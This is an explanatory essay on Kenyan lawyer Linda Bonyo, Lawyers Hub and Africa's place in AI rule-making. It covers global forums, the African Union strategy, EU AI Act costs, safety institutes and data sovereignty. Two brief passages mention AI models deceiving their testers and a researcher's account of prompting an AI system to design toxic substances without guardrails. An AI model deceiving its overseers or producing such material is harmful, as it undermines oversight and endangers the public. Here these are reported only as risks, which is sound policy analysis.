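# Linda Bonyo's case for African voices in global AI governance

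## Linda Bonyo, Lawyers Hub and Africa's place in AI rule-making

Linda Bonyo is a Kenyan lawyer who founded and runs Lawyers Hub, a digital law organisation in Nairobi. She works on AI governance, which covers the laws, standards, institutions and policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Bonyo argues that African states should help write the rules for AI instead of adopting rules made in Europe, the United States or China.

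Bonyo's argument has four parts. African governments and experts need a place in the forums where countries negotiate over AI. The rules need to fit local conditions. *Deliberate, inclusive AI policies to empower women in Africa* (2024), a write-up on the website of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, quotes Bonyo telling a panel in March 2024, "We have our own context." African countries also need data sovereignty, which is the power of a country or community to decide who stores and uses data about its people and who profits from it. Finally, they need the skills and money to govern AI, including trained judges and regulators and funds for air fares.

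These parts depend on one another. A delegate with a seat in Geneva but no technical staff at home will struggle to amend a draft, and even a national law well suited to local conditions may do little to constrain a model that a foreign company trained abroad.

### Career and organisation

Bonyo worked in other areas of law before turning to AI. Koba (2022), in *Africa*, a profile for the news site We Are Tech Africa, reports that she began her career at a Kenyan child rights foundation in 2010. She then worked on governance and policy for the anti-corruption group Transparency International and practised immigration law from 2014 until 2017, the year she started Lawyers Hub. She is an advocate of the High Court of Kenya. In an early interview, Waguma, in *Tech Shows the Way*, described Lawyers Hub as a community space where lawyers could learn digital skills, and which also did some policy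 advocacy. Bonyo's complaint in those years, as she told Koba, was that lawyers and regulators were "caught in a maze on what exactly innovation and tech means" for regulation.

Much of Lawyers Hub's early work concerned start-ups. According to Legal IT Insider's *TechCrunch features Kenya's Lawyers Hub as it "gains traction"*, a feature on the technology news site TechCrunch covered the organisation's work helping young companies comply with regulation and prepare to raise funds. Legal IT Insider also credits Bonyo with contributing to Kenya's Data Protection Act. We Are Tech Africa's *Lawyers Hub Supports Legaltech Innovation in Kenya* lists the organisation's other programmes, including a training institute with courses on AI, cybersecurity and data protection, an association for people in law and technology, and an accelerator for start-ups. The newest programme is the Africa AI Policy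 Lab, which publishes research and an index of AI governance across African states. Bonyo separately owns Bonyo Law, a technology law firm with clients inside and outside Africa, so she practises technology law as well as advocating changes to it.

Harvard Kennedy School's *Linda Bonyo*, a profile for a 2026–27 fellowship on technology and human rights, has the fullest list of her public posts. She sits on the African Union's working group on AI and contributed to the technical committee behind the Union's data policy framework. In 2025 she joined a working group on data governance under the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which includes governments, companies, academics and civil society. She served on the World Economic Forum's council on technology policy from 2023 to 2025 and on one on autonomous systems from 2025 to 2026. She has also advised African governments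 on data, digital identity and AI policy as a consultant to the UN Economic Commission for Africa and the German development agency GIZ, and she co-chaired the human rights cluster at a new UN forum on AI in July 2026.

All of this work is advisory. Bonyo attends meetings where people discuss and sometimes draft texts, but governments decide whether to adopt them.

### The 2022 festival

Bonyo's best-known project is the Africa Law Tech Festival, which Lawyers Hub has convened since 2020. The World Economic Forum's *Linda Bonyo* puts attendance at 2,500 professionals a year, while Lawyers Hub's *Africa Law Tech Festival* advertises more than 11,000 attendees from over 75 countries. The larger number is probably a running total, since the organisers counted some 1,200 people in 2020 and 7,500 at the virtual edition in 2021.

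The theme of the third festival, in June 2022, was an "Africa-Europe Artificial Intelligence Policy Dialogue". The plan announced in TheNigeriaLawyer (2022) included a digital rights concert and a two-day conference in Nairobi, then a policy hackathon in Paris to draft an AI policy roadmap for Africa, with further dialogues in Accra, Cape Town, Lagos, Geneva, Brussels and London. Lawyers Hub's later list confirms the theme and dates but gives only Nairobi as the venue, so the European events are best treated as planned rather than confirmed.

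Bonyo did go to Berlin that month. At re:publica, a large conference on digital society, she and the technology policy researcher Frederike Kaltheuner had a session in which they planned to compare African technology policy with the EU's, according to re:publica's *Tech Policy in Africa*. She also co-hosted an informal meet-up on how different countries and bodies approach AI policy, which was open to "absolute newcomers", according to re:publica's *Let´s Talk about AI Policy*.

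Bonyo wants African rules, but the festival focused on European ones. Robert Karanja of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic funder of the event, gave part of the reason at the launch. Since the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, similar laws had multiplied in Africa. The EU AI Act, which sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is, was still a draft, so African lawyers had time to study it before their own parliaments used it as a model. TheNigeriaLawyer paraphrases Bonyo as hoping that policymakers, lawyers and start-ups would understand the legal context in which Europe makes its laws.

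### Where countries make the rules

No single body makes the rules for AI. Four kinds of forum matter most, and African states have a different standing in each.

African countries have the same vote as every other member at the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024. In 2021, the members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, unanimously adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI with ten principles, including transparency, privacy and accountability. Neither text is binding. The newest UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is open to all member states and other stakeholders and first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Its mandate comes from the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, according to a guide for African participants in *AI Futures* (2026), from the policy research institute Research ICT Africa.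 African organisations prepared for the Dialogue in some detail. Research ICT Africa drew up its own agenda so that it would not just be responding to other people's, and the African Observatory on Responsible AI's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* drew on consultations with experts across the continent.

Lawyers Hub had already tried this kind of preparation on a smaller scale. When a UN advisory body on AI published an interim report, Lawyers Hub invited subscribers to a Kenyan technology policy mailing list to discuss Africa's response online, in a notice titled *UN Interim Report on Artificial Intelligence*.

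The OECD has no African member states, but its 2019 AI principles have shaped policy well beyond its membership. African governments can sign up to the principles, as Egypt has, and African experts can take part by invitation. In March 2024, Bonyo spoke on a panel that was part of a joint dialogue between the OECD and the African Union, supported by Britain. She asked the OECD to bring more African partners, and more women, into the expert groups that work on its AI frameworks.

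Technical standards come from a joint committee of two international bodies, the ISO and the IEC. National standards institutes hold the seats, and Kenya's is the Kenya Bureau of Standards. Full participants vote on drafts, and observers can read them and comment. Taking part means paying engineers to follow specialised drafts for years. A standard can have more practical effect than a UN resolution because regulators and large customers may require companies to meet it. *Defining an alternative path for AI governance in the Global South* (2026), from the French development agency AFD, states that African countries remain underrepresented in setting international standards. It gives no count of seats or votes, so the size of the gap is unclear, but the cost of participation alone makes the claim plausible.

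The fourth forum is the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The host government decides who is invited. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda joined the declaration at Bletchley, and Kenya later entered an international network of AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. In an interview with Bonyo in *Against All Odds*, Botti-Lodovico (2024) noted that few other African governments had taken up the idea of such an institute by late 2024.

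So African states have equal standing where the texts are non-binding, but they are only guests or part-time participants in much of the more technical work. More seats would help with only some of this. In *Priorities for Africa*, a policy brief for the Stimson Center in Washington, Tombe (2026) argues that global governance will not be enough for Africa, which is more exposed to AI's harms and has limited infrastructure and influence, and that regional and national responses must also be stronger.

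### What African governments have agreed

The main regional response is the Continental AI Strategy, the African Union's common plan for AI. African ministers for information and communication technology endorsed it in June 2024, according to allAfrica's *Stakeholders call for balanced AI regulations to harness its potential*. The Union's Executive Council, made up of ministers from all the member states, also endorsed it at its session in Accra on 18–19 July.

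The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) has five focus areas: using AI's benefits, addressing its risks, building capabilities, cooperating regionally and internationally, and attracting investment. Fifteen action areas follow from these, and several closely match Bonyo's argument. The first is a system of regional and national AI governance and regulation. The sixth covers datasets and computing infrastructure, and the eighth covers skills. The eleventh covers technical standards for safety and security, and the fourteenth is "accelerated African participation in global AI governance". The Union's Commission is to write a five-year implementation plan and hold an annual conference on AI safety and security. Member states are to develop their own national strategies.

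Bonyo's contribution to the strategy helps explain the resemblance. The acknowledgements thank her by name, next to Rachel Adams, a specialist in AI policy and human rights. Bonyo told Botti-Lodovico that women had played a leading part in the drafting, and called the result "the most successful show of how far AI has come within the African continent". The acknowledgements list several dozen people, most of them officials of the Union, its regional blocs and UN agencies, but do not show how much of the text is hers.

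The strategy creates no legal duties. The commissioner who introduced it urged governments to bring it into national policy, and its drafters conceded that success would depend on coordination and funding.

Ministers and other senior representatives signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in Kigali, Rwanda, on 4 April 2025. *The African Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a commentary by the French law firm DDG, reports that the African Union, the intergovernmental alliance Smart Africa and 54 governments endorsed it. The figure of 54 is the firm's own and would include nearly every state on the continent. The declaration's central commitment is a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, drawn from public, private and philanthropic sources. The signatories also backed a scientific panel of experts from Africa and the diaspora, a framework for African open datasets and AI models,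 and an Africa AI Council under Smart Africa's steering committee.

DDG calls this the most ambitious AI policy framework the continent has had. It probably is on paper, but the $60 billion is a target, and a declaration cannot oblige anyone to contribute. Together, the two texts cover all four parts of Bonyo's case, so African governments have already accepted most of it in principle. The harder questions are about implementation within Africa and whether anyone outside the continent has to listen.

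### Sources and funders

Bonyo has made her case mostly in speech and has signed few articles on AI rules. The OECD's author page, *Linda Bonyo*, lists one publication, the write-up of the March 2024 panel, where she is one of several speakers. The Harvard profile mentions a 2025 academic study she co-authored on the regulation of digital microcredit in Kenya. She has appeared on broadcasters including the BBC, Deutsche Welle and France 24, according to re:publica's 2022 speaker page, *Linda Bonyo*. Press coverage of her is not always about AI, as the TechCrunch feature shows.

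The panel write-up is the best source for Bonyo's own words because it quotes her at length. The longer interview of October 2024 is mostly paraphrase with short quotations, and the emphasis in Botti-Lodovico's summaries may be the interviewer's rather than Bonyo's. The two Lawyers Hub reports are institutional documents. Bonyo was one of three people on the editorial team of Lawyers Hub's *5 Years of AI Regulation in Africa* (2024), so it is fair to connect her with its argument but not to quote its sentences as hers. According to TechTrendsKE's *Lawyers Hub Report Tracks Africa's Growing Influence in AI Policy* (2026), the second report, on cooperation between Africa and Europe, came out in Nairobi on 12 May 2026.

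The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American funder, has ties to most of the 2024 material. It supported the August report, and Botti-Lodovico, who conducted the October interview, is its storytelling and advocacy lead, as the article discloses. In December the foundation's *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024) listed a $250,000 grant to Lawyers Hub for the Africa AI Policy Lab and quoted Bonyo thanking the foundation for its introductions to policymakers and industry. The foundation's *As the World Races to Accelerate AI* (2025) lists another $300,000 for the Lab. These ties don't make the claims wrong, but where the report and the interview agree, the interview does not independently confirm the report.

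A different backer, AFD, supported the 2026 report and has a more direct stake. AFD belongs to the French state, and France is a party to the relationship that the report aims to reform. AFD has since cited the findings when presenting its own work on AI in Africa.

Other funders gave smaller sums. Luminate's *Lawyers Hub* records $75,000 from the foundation in 2022, and the Robert Bosch Stiftung, a German foundation, made Bonyo's trip to re:publica possible. The 2023 festival had help from Kenya's data protection authority, which enforces the country's privacy law, and from GIZ, Mozilla and the Open Society Foundation. Lawyers Hub thus relies heavily on American and European money to argue that Africans should write Africa's AI rules. This is awkward for the organisation, but it is also fair evidence for what Bonyo says about funding.

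## What Bonyo argued in 2024 about local rules and borrowed ones

In 2024 Lawyers Hub and Bonyo each advised African countries to borrow selectively from foreign AI rules. Lawyers Hub did so in August in *5 Years of AI Regulation in Africa*, a survey of policy from 2019 to 2024 that Bonyo helped to edit. Bonyo did so in her interview with Botti-Lodovico, which is mainly about women and appeared on the website Tech Policy Press at the end of October.

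### The case for selective borrowing

Africa had little AI regulation to survey. By Lawyers Hub's count, nine African countries had a national AI strategy or policy in August 2024. None had a dedicated AI law, although Mauritius had rules for AI in financial services. Elsewhere, the only rules in force that affected AI were usually data protection laws, whose drafters had not had AI in mind. In 25 countries, these laws gave people limited protection against certain decisions that a computer makes alone. In eight others, including Egypt and Senegal, they did not appear to regulate such decisions.

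The editors saw an advantage in this late start. They reasoned that because AI was still new in Africa, governments could learn from the West's mistakes before writing their own laws. Frameworks from richer countries could provide a structure, but Africans should decide what went into it. Africans had a chance to "borrow only the aspects of AI that will favour our continent".

But the report also lists this late start as a barrier. Regulators usually work from known uses and harms, and the editors concede that African regulators have few local examples. Foreign experience fills that gap only where the harms are similar. Regulators may also have less time to learn than the argument implies. According to the chapter on southern Africa, companies and public bodies are adopting AI rapidly, and it is not too early to discuss ethics.

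### Barriers and recommendations

Lawyers Hub lists seven barriers to regulation. Some would be familiar anywhere. Legislation moves more slowly than technology, and AI has so many uses that a single law will probably be too strict for some and too lax for others. Other barriers are more specific to Africa. Governments dealing with insecurity and economic trouble give AI a low priority. Most of the expertise is in private companies, and officials often fail to consult the experts who are available.

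The barrier closest to Bonyo's argument is what the editors call "copying syndrome", in which governments copy foreign laws, such as the EU's GDPR, without adapting them to local needs or enforcement resources. The editors warn that such laws can hold back innovation and keep countries dependent on foreign standards.

This is plausible, but the passage names no African law that failed for this reason. The editors' own survey also complicates the charge, because copying has done some good if data protection laws are Africans' main protection against automated decisions and many of those laws follow the GDPR. Laws written locally aren't always sensible either. A 2023 Kenyan bill proposed fines of up to a million shillings (about $6,250) or two years in prison for robotics and AI businesses that failed to register with a professional society.

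A separate list covers obstacles to AI itself. About 43% of Africans used the internet in 2021, against 66% of people worldwide. Fixed broadband cost an estimated 14.8% of average monthly income per person, against 2.9% globally. These figures also matter for regulation, because someone who is offline can't easily exercise a right to challenge a decision through an online form.

The recommendations fall under four headings:

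- **Policy:** Governments should write rules for local conditions and avoid copying foreign ones. They should also carry out the Continental AI Strategy.
- **Regional cooperation:** Countries and regional blocs should agree uniform obligations, so that companies do not face a different law at every border.
- **Research:** Governments should identify gaps in African AI research, connect research centres and offer tax breaks and grants.
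- **Inclusion:** Women, young people and rural communities should have a say in how AI develops. Developers should face regular audits for bias.

The editors give no costs for any of this. They also borrow from Europe themselves when they argue for regional rules. Their call for "a consistent and high level of protection across the continent" closely follows the preamble to the EU AI Act, with "the continent" in place of "the Union". The borrowing is reasonable, since the EU has long experience of making one market out of many countries, but it shows how hard it is to draft African rules without European models.

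### Missing data about women

In the interview, Bonyo's main concern about foreign models was the lack of gender-disaggregated data, meaning figures that separate women from men. "AI sits on the bedrock of already broken infrastructure and data poverty," she told Botti-Lodovico. The remedies in the interview are more representative datasets, better collection methods and continued checks as the data changes.

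Bonyo also said that such gaps arise because most businesses that African women run are informal, and their owners often struggle to open bank accounts, deal with tax law or attract investors. A woman may therefore trade successfully for years and have almost nothing in the records a lender uses.

An example with invented numbers shows how that could lead to a wrong decision. A lender builds a scoring model from the records of 1,000 past borrowers who had no bank account. Of the 950 men, 760 (80%) repaid, and of the 50 women, 48 (96%) repaid. The lender never recorded anyone's sex, so the model predicts the same repayment rate, about 81%, for the whole group. The lender approves only applicants whose predicted rate is above 90%. When a market trader with no bank account applies for a loan, the lender refuses her, although women in her position nearly always repaid.

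With data on sex, the lender or a regulator could find the problem. Fixing it is harder, because fifty women is a small sample and a lender that added sex to the model might break discrimination law. The lender would probably do better to collect other evidence of reliability, such as a trader's payments to suppliers.

There is less real evidence on lending. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) cites one anecdotal account from South Africa, in which historical data that left out black women led to more rejected loan applications. The paper has firmer numbers for face-analysis software. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that such software made errors on 34.7% of dark-skinned women but only 0.8% of light-skinned men, a difference that an overall average would have mostly hidden.

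### Judges, equality bodies and presidents

Better data would help the trader only if someone could act on it. Bonyo wanted technical training for Africa's judges, about four in ten of whom are women, according to the interview. She also wanted stronger equality bodies, such as Kenya's National Gender and Equality Commission. These bodies often lack money, staff and political independence, and presidents usually appoint their members.

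Yet Bonyo also thought presidential orders could get results quickly. She praised US President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI for prompting federal agencies to act. If an African president ordered a national framework for gender-disaggregated data, she said, "it's relatively straightforward for agencies within that nation to implement such a mandate".

The weakness of this method soon became clear in the United States, where President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than three months after the interview appeared. A directive can start data collection quickly, but a statute and a protected budget would make the collection more likely to survive a change of president. There is also some tension between asking presidents to lead on equality and complaining that they control the equality commissions.

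### The safety institutes

Bonyo was most open to foreign models on safety. For AI safety institutes, she recommended an approach that "borrows from what the UK and US are already doing". Botti-Lodovico describes the aim as regulation that can adapt to circumstances while staying aligned with other countries. This makes it hard to read Bonyo as an opponent of Western rules in general.

Both institutes have since been renamed. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Segun and colleagues use "AI safety" to cover any unintended harm, including large social and economic effects, while they use "AI security" mostly for protecting systems from malicious interference and using AI for cyber-defence. Both institutes still test advanced models, but a government that copied them now might adopt narrower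 priorities than Bonyo had in mind.

Africa had no dedicated AI safety institute when Segun and colleagues published their paper in August 2025. They cite an index that found evidence of work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries. The index's researchers stopped collecting data in November 2023, so it misses later policies, including South Africa's 2024 draft framework.

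Several new bodies and plans have appeared since. The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation led by Rachel Adams, launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security on 28 September 2025 (Julius, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*, 2025). The hub does research and training with money from Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry (Global Center on AI Governance, *Annual Report 2025/2026*, 2026). It is a university project and has no governmental authority.

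Eswatini has come closer to a public institute. Its standards authority and a partner organisation, AICE Africa, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre on 27 October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026). The centre would test AI systems against international standards while taking account of African languages, data and social conditions, an approach that resembles the selective borrowing Lawyers Hub recommended. The testing laboratory is still a proposal. The centre will first modernise the standards authority's own operations, and it cannot offer certification until it has validated tests, qualified staff and accreditation.

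Kenya is working with Britain, Australia and other countries on a declaration about AI safety, with a particular interest in protecting children, according to Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* recommends that the Africa AI Council set up a permanent task force, but a regional body is still only a proposal. So Africa has a research hub and one very new national centre, but apparently still no regional institute that tests the most advanced models.

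### Whether a borrowed institute could measure African harms

Even a well-funded copy of the British institute might look for the wrong problems. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive its testers or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks come from how institutions use a system and whether people can challenge the results. Her examples include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers and an automated welfare system with no appeals process. She argues that international safety work concentrates on model risks, so a model can pass every advanced test and still do harm in a country whose languages and institutions the testers never considered.

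Her clearest example is translation. A UN scientific panel reported that machines had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. Neither a test for dangerous chemical knowledge nor a medical exam in English would detect this error.

Orembo also thinks that many safety measures depend on institutions that their designers take for granted. Suppose a company admits in a report that its system makes more errors for some users. That admission may force a correction in a country with an active press, a capable data protection authority and working courts, but it may have no effect elsewhere.

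Orembo accepts that the risks from advanced models are legitimate concerns, and there is African evidence for them. According to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*, Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI described at a September 2025 webinar how he had prompted an AI system to design toxic substances without safety guardrails, and concluded that the potential for misuse was significant. An African institute that studied only local deployment would leave others to judge whether such systems were safe.

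Segun and colleagues try to cover both. Their plan has five parts: a policy approach based on human rights, an African AI Safety Institute, public education, an early warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages, and an annual African Union forum. The institute would test African models, study regional risks and seek enough computing power to evaluate the most advanced foreign models. Orembo also favours a regional institute under the African Union, because few of the continent's 54 countries could staff one alone. This agreement is less independent than it looks, because Orembo and Scott Timcke, one of Segun's co-authors, both work at Research ICT Africa, and another co-author, Adams, also advised on the Continental AI Strategy.

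A lack of computing power seriously limits part of the plan. Segun and colleagues put Africa's share of the world's supercomputers below 1%, and they expect the shortage to make complex automated tests of advanced models difficult. Many deployment tests would need much less computing power. To check a medical translation tool, for instance, researchers could run ordinary clinic instructions through it and ask nurses who speak the language to mark the dangerous errors. This would still take skilled people and money. An African institute could therefore begin by testing for the harms that Orembo describes and add advanced model testing as it gained equipment.

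A new African body would also need access to information. The existing institutes mostly test models under voluntary agreements with developers, and a new body would have less bargaining power. In the loan example, investigators would need more than access to the model. They would need the lender's decisions and repayment records, separated by sex, and probably a legal right to demand them. Community groups could supply reports of harms that never reach official records. The African Hub has begun to work with such groups on registers of AI harms to women and girls.

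An institute that found the fault in the lending model would still have to pass the case to a regulator or court with the power to order a change. The outcome would then depend on the judges and underfunded public bodies Bonyo discussed in her interview, and the British and American institutes offer no template for those.

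## The 2026 report on Africa, Europe and the EU AI Act

In 2026 Lawyers Hub shifted its focus from what Africa should borrow from Europe to what Europe owes Africa in return. Its AFD-supported report, *Africa–Europe Cooperation on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 12 May at the Africa Forward Summit, a meeting between France and African countries in Nairobi. The keynote speakers were Clara Chappaz, a French digital policy official, and Bitange Ndemo, a Kenyan academic and former ICT ministry official. TechTrendsKE quotes "the organisers" at the launch, but not Bonyo.

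Lawyers Hub mainly argues that African countries have become much better equipped to regulate technology without gaining a matching say in global rules. According to the technology news site iAfrica (2026), about 45 of them have data protection laws, and 39 have a working data protection authority, up from fewer than ten in 2015. Yet the EU wrote its AI Act without African input, rich countries negotiated the OECD's AI principles, and Europeans and North Americans dominate the ISO and IEC committees on AI standards. The OECD's AI principles are voluntary, although iAfrica describes the organization's standards as binding.

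The evidence of growing capacity is weaker than the evidence of missing influence, because the number of authorities that have opened doesn't measure what they can do. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes authorities that cannot afford investigations or staff who understand AI. Nigeria's government has been sued for failing to fund its authority, Mauritius's authority has complained of budget cuts, and the Kenyan policy network KICTANet found that a lack of money and staff was affecting the independence of Kenya's authority.

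Lawyers Hub recognises the problem. According to *The AI Scramble*, a commentary on the report (Gichana, 2026), it contrasts African regulators' modest budgets with the resources of their European and American counterparts. But this gap helps explain the lack of influence. The EU can shape companies' behaviour abroad because they want access to its large single market and because its regulators can investigate them. Dozens of small authorities enforcing separate national laws have much less bargaining power.

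### The American, Chinese and European approaches

Lawyers Hub identifies three powers competing to shape AI rules. The United States favours market-led governance, and a presidential order of July 2025 made exporting American AI technology a priority. Gichana adds that the US government wants to build computing infrastructure quickly and remove regulations that might slow companies down. China concentrates on infrastructure, expanding its presence in Africa through Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and the Digital Silk Road, its programme of technology projects abroad, while regulating AI tightly at home. The EU promotes a model based on legal rights, with the AI Act at its centre.

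An African government could combine all three kinds of influence by renting computing power from Huawei, buying an American model and passing a law based on the European one. American and Chinese influence comes largely through purchases, which a ministry can make without a vote in parliament. Legislators can amend a European-style bill before it becomes law, so Europe may be the easiest of the three to negotiate with.

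Gichana also points to Britain and Singapore as other models. Britain relies on existing regulators for each sector, while Singapore has a voluntary framework that covers how an organisation uses a system.

Leaders at the Nairobi summit endorsed what they called a "third path" on AI. People Daily's *Forward Summit declaration* (2026) describes this path as a way to reduce Africa's dependence on concentrated global technological powers. AFD uses the same phrase for an alternative to the Chinese and American approaches. AFD's version suits Europe better, since much of Lawyers Hub's complaint is about African dependence on European rules.

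### How the EU AI Act applies outside Europe

The Act sorts uses of AI into prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk categories. It can apply to a company with no office in Europe if the company sells an AI system in the EU or puts one into service there. It can also apply if people in the EU use the system's output, even if the computers and staff are elsewhere.

Suppose a company in Lagos ranks job applicants for an employer in Lyon. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company would have to manage risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and appoint a representative in the EU. If it sold the same software only to Nigerian employers for jobs in Nigeria, the Act would not apply. A company offering a simple customer-service chatbot in Europe would mainly have to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

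In *Europe's AI Act and Nigeria's digital bill*, Akinniranye warns Nigerian businesses with European clients that some duties already apply to companies outside the EU. Nigeria's proposed Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill could add domestic oversight, so a company that exports software might have to satisfy two regulators.

Companies can also apply European rules in places where no law requires them to. A large company may find it cheaper to build one compliant product for the whole world than a separate version for Europe. Scholars call this the "Brussels effect". It can protect African users whose own governments have no AI law, but those users had no part in choosing the protections.

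### What the €400,000 covers

Lawyers Hub cites initial costs of €193,000 to €330,000, rising above €400,000 with annual maintenance. The same figures appear in a 2021 study that the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, prepared for the European Commission while the Act was still a proposal. They cover only a new quality management system, which is the set of procedures, records and staff responsibilities that a company uses to control how it designs, tests and corrects its products. The study put upkeep at €71,400 a year, which brings the upper estimate to €401,400.

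This figure is the cost for a company that provides high-risk AI and has no quality management system. A company that already has one would pay less, and the Act doesn't require one from most companies that provide only lower-risk AI. An African government doesn't take on these costs by using AI in its own country. However, the figure excludes the cost of testing and documenting each product.

The sum could still be prohibitive for a small exporter. Consider a hypothetical 12-person company in Nairobi that has no quality management system. It earns €200,000 a year from European employers who use its recruitment software, and €40,000 of that is profit.

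| | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Setting up the system | €193,000 | €330,000 |
| Five years of upkeep | €357,000 | €357,000 |
| Five-year cost | €550,000 | €687,000 |
| Five-year profit from Europe before these costs | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Loss from staying in Europe | €350,000 | €487,000 |

The company would do better to leave the European market or license its software to a larger firm that already had such a system.

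Its real costs would probably be lower than these, because it would pay Kenyan salaries for much of the work and the Act allows a quality management system to be proportionate to a company's size. Companies with fewer than ten employees can meet some of the requirements in a simplified way. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would extend that concession to other small and medium-sized companies. It would also delay the rules for recruitment software and most other listed high-risk uses until December 2027 at the latest. In May 2026 Gichana still described the changes as proposed.

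A delay would only change when the Nairobi company paid. Simpler requirements could reduce the bill, but even half the lower estimate would be €275,000 over five years, still more than the company's European profit. Lawyers Hub therefore has a fair complaint on behalf of small exporters of high-risk AI, though the figure is weak evidence about African companies in general.

### The five proposals

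Lawyers Hub wants to replace dependence on European rules with co-governance, in which Africa and Europe shape AI rules together. It proposes five measures, the largest sum being $200 million over five years, or $40 million a year, for an Africa AI Governance Capacity Fund. If the fund divided the money equally among the 39 working data protection authorities, each would receive about $1 million a year. This could pay for engineers, investigators and travel to standards meetings, but not for the computing power needed to test the most advanced models.

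A second proposal is a regular dialogue on AI regulation between African and European data protection authorities. African officials could learn about European guidance early and get help with cross-border investigations. However, data protection authorities are only partly responsible for the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and other national authorities check many high-risk systems. These bodies would need to join the dialogue for African officials to reach the people who make most of the decisions.

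Lawyers Hub also wants African participation in the EU's "adequacy" process. Under the GDPR, the European Commission decides whether another country protects personal data well enough for European companies to send it there without extra safeguards. A favourable decision would make it easier for a Kenyan company to process records for a European client. The EU now judges the other country's law by European standards. African participation could make the criteria and the reasons for refusal easier to challenge, but the EU is unlikely to give up the final decision.

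The fourth proposal is an electoral AI protocol between the African Union and the EU, to be ready before elections due in 2027 in Kenya, Nigeria and other countries. Election officials could use it to share evidence of faked recordings and agree on how to contact social media companies. The protocol alone would not give African election commissions power over foreign platforms.

The last is a joint research consortium under African principal investigators, the scientists who lead a project and control its budget. It may be the easiest to set up, because funders could make African leadership a condition of their grants. African researchers could then choose to study errors in Hausa or Amharic, for example, instead of collecting data for a project someone in Europe designed.

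None of the five measures would give African governments a vote on European law. They would improve consultation and fund expertise, which is useful but falls short of what "co-governance" suggests.

Lawyers Hub presents all this as an economic question as well as a political one, but the economic projections are shaky. iAfrica cites a projection that AI could add $2.9 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030 and create 500,000 jobs a year. It also cites an initiative by the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme that projects about $1 trillion and up to 40 million jobs by 2035. The second forecast has a later date but about a third of the money and many times more jobs, and neither forecast helps much in setting a regulator's budget.

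### Data colonialism and data sovereignty

Lawyers Hub treats data colonialism as one of the main problems for African governments. The charge is that foreign companies take data and its profits from poorer regions much as colonial powers took raw materials. Gichana gives agriculture, finance, health and online commerce as examples. Africans produce the data, but foreign companies often own the servers, write the contracts and keep most of the profit.

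The comparison was already familiar in African politics. *Pan-African Parliament calls for urgent AI safeguards, data sovereignty* (2025), New Vision's report on a July 2025 debate at the parliament, cites Danielle Coleman of the University of Michigan Law School, who describes digital colonialism as a modern "Scramble for Africa". Coleman argues that weak data protection laws and Western ownership of infrastructure leave people open to exploitation.

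The analogy with mining is limited because copying data doesn't deplete it as mining depletes copper. A farmer still has her harvest records after a company copies them. The harm comes from lost privacy, lost bargaining power and an unequal share of the proceeds. Keeping data inside a country may therefore do less good than changing the terms on which companies use it.

For a farming app, data sovereignty would require a law that covered the foreign company processing the data. The farmers' cooperative would need a contract that limited resale and gave its members a share of the income. A regulator would need the right to inspect the company's records, and would need staff who could understand them. The government would also need a choice of places to store sensitive data, so that no single supplier could dictate the terms.

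Africa has 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, according to *Bridging the Gap* (2026), a Lawyers Hub article on the organisation's governance index. Most of that capacity is in a few countries, including South Africa, Egypt and Kenya. Lawyers Hub concludes that most African states cannot achieve technological sovereignty on their own and should pursue it through groups of neighbouring countries.

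Data localisation, a legal duty to keep data on servers inside a country, can work against data sovereignty. CIPESA, an African digital policy organisation based in Kampala, warns that broad controls on data can turn into localisation and hinder data flows within Africa. If Uganda, Rwanda and Tanzania each required health records to stay within their borders, a company with clinics in all three would need three sets of servers and might be unable to combine the records to train a diagnostic tool. A large American cloud provider could absorb the expense more easily than a local start-up could. It might even own the servers in all three countries, and much of the profit would then still go abroad.

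Narrower rules would avoid some of this. Governments could require local storage for a few kinds of data, such as military records, and let other data move between African countries with compatible protections. West Africa has a head start because its regional bloc, ECOWAS, has what Lawyers Hub counts as the continent's only binding regional framework. But compatible laws will do little if regulators can't enforce them.

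### Kenya's AI Bill

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 is a good test of Lawyers Hub's argument because a Kenyan legislator wrote it, but much of its structure is European. Senator Karen Nyamu introduced the bill, which appeared in the official gazette on 19 February 2026. It was still a draft in June, according to Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u's analysis in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026).

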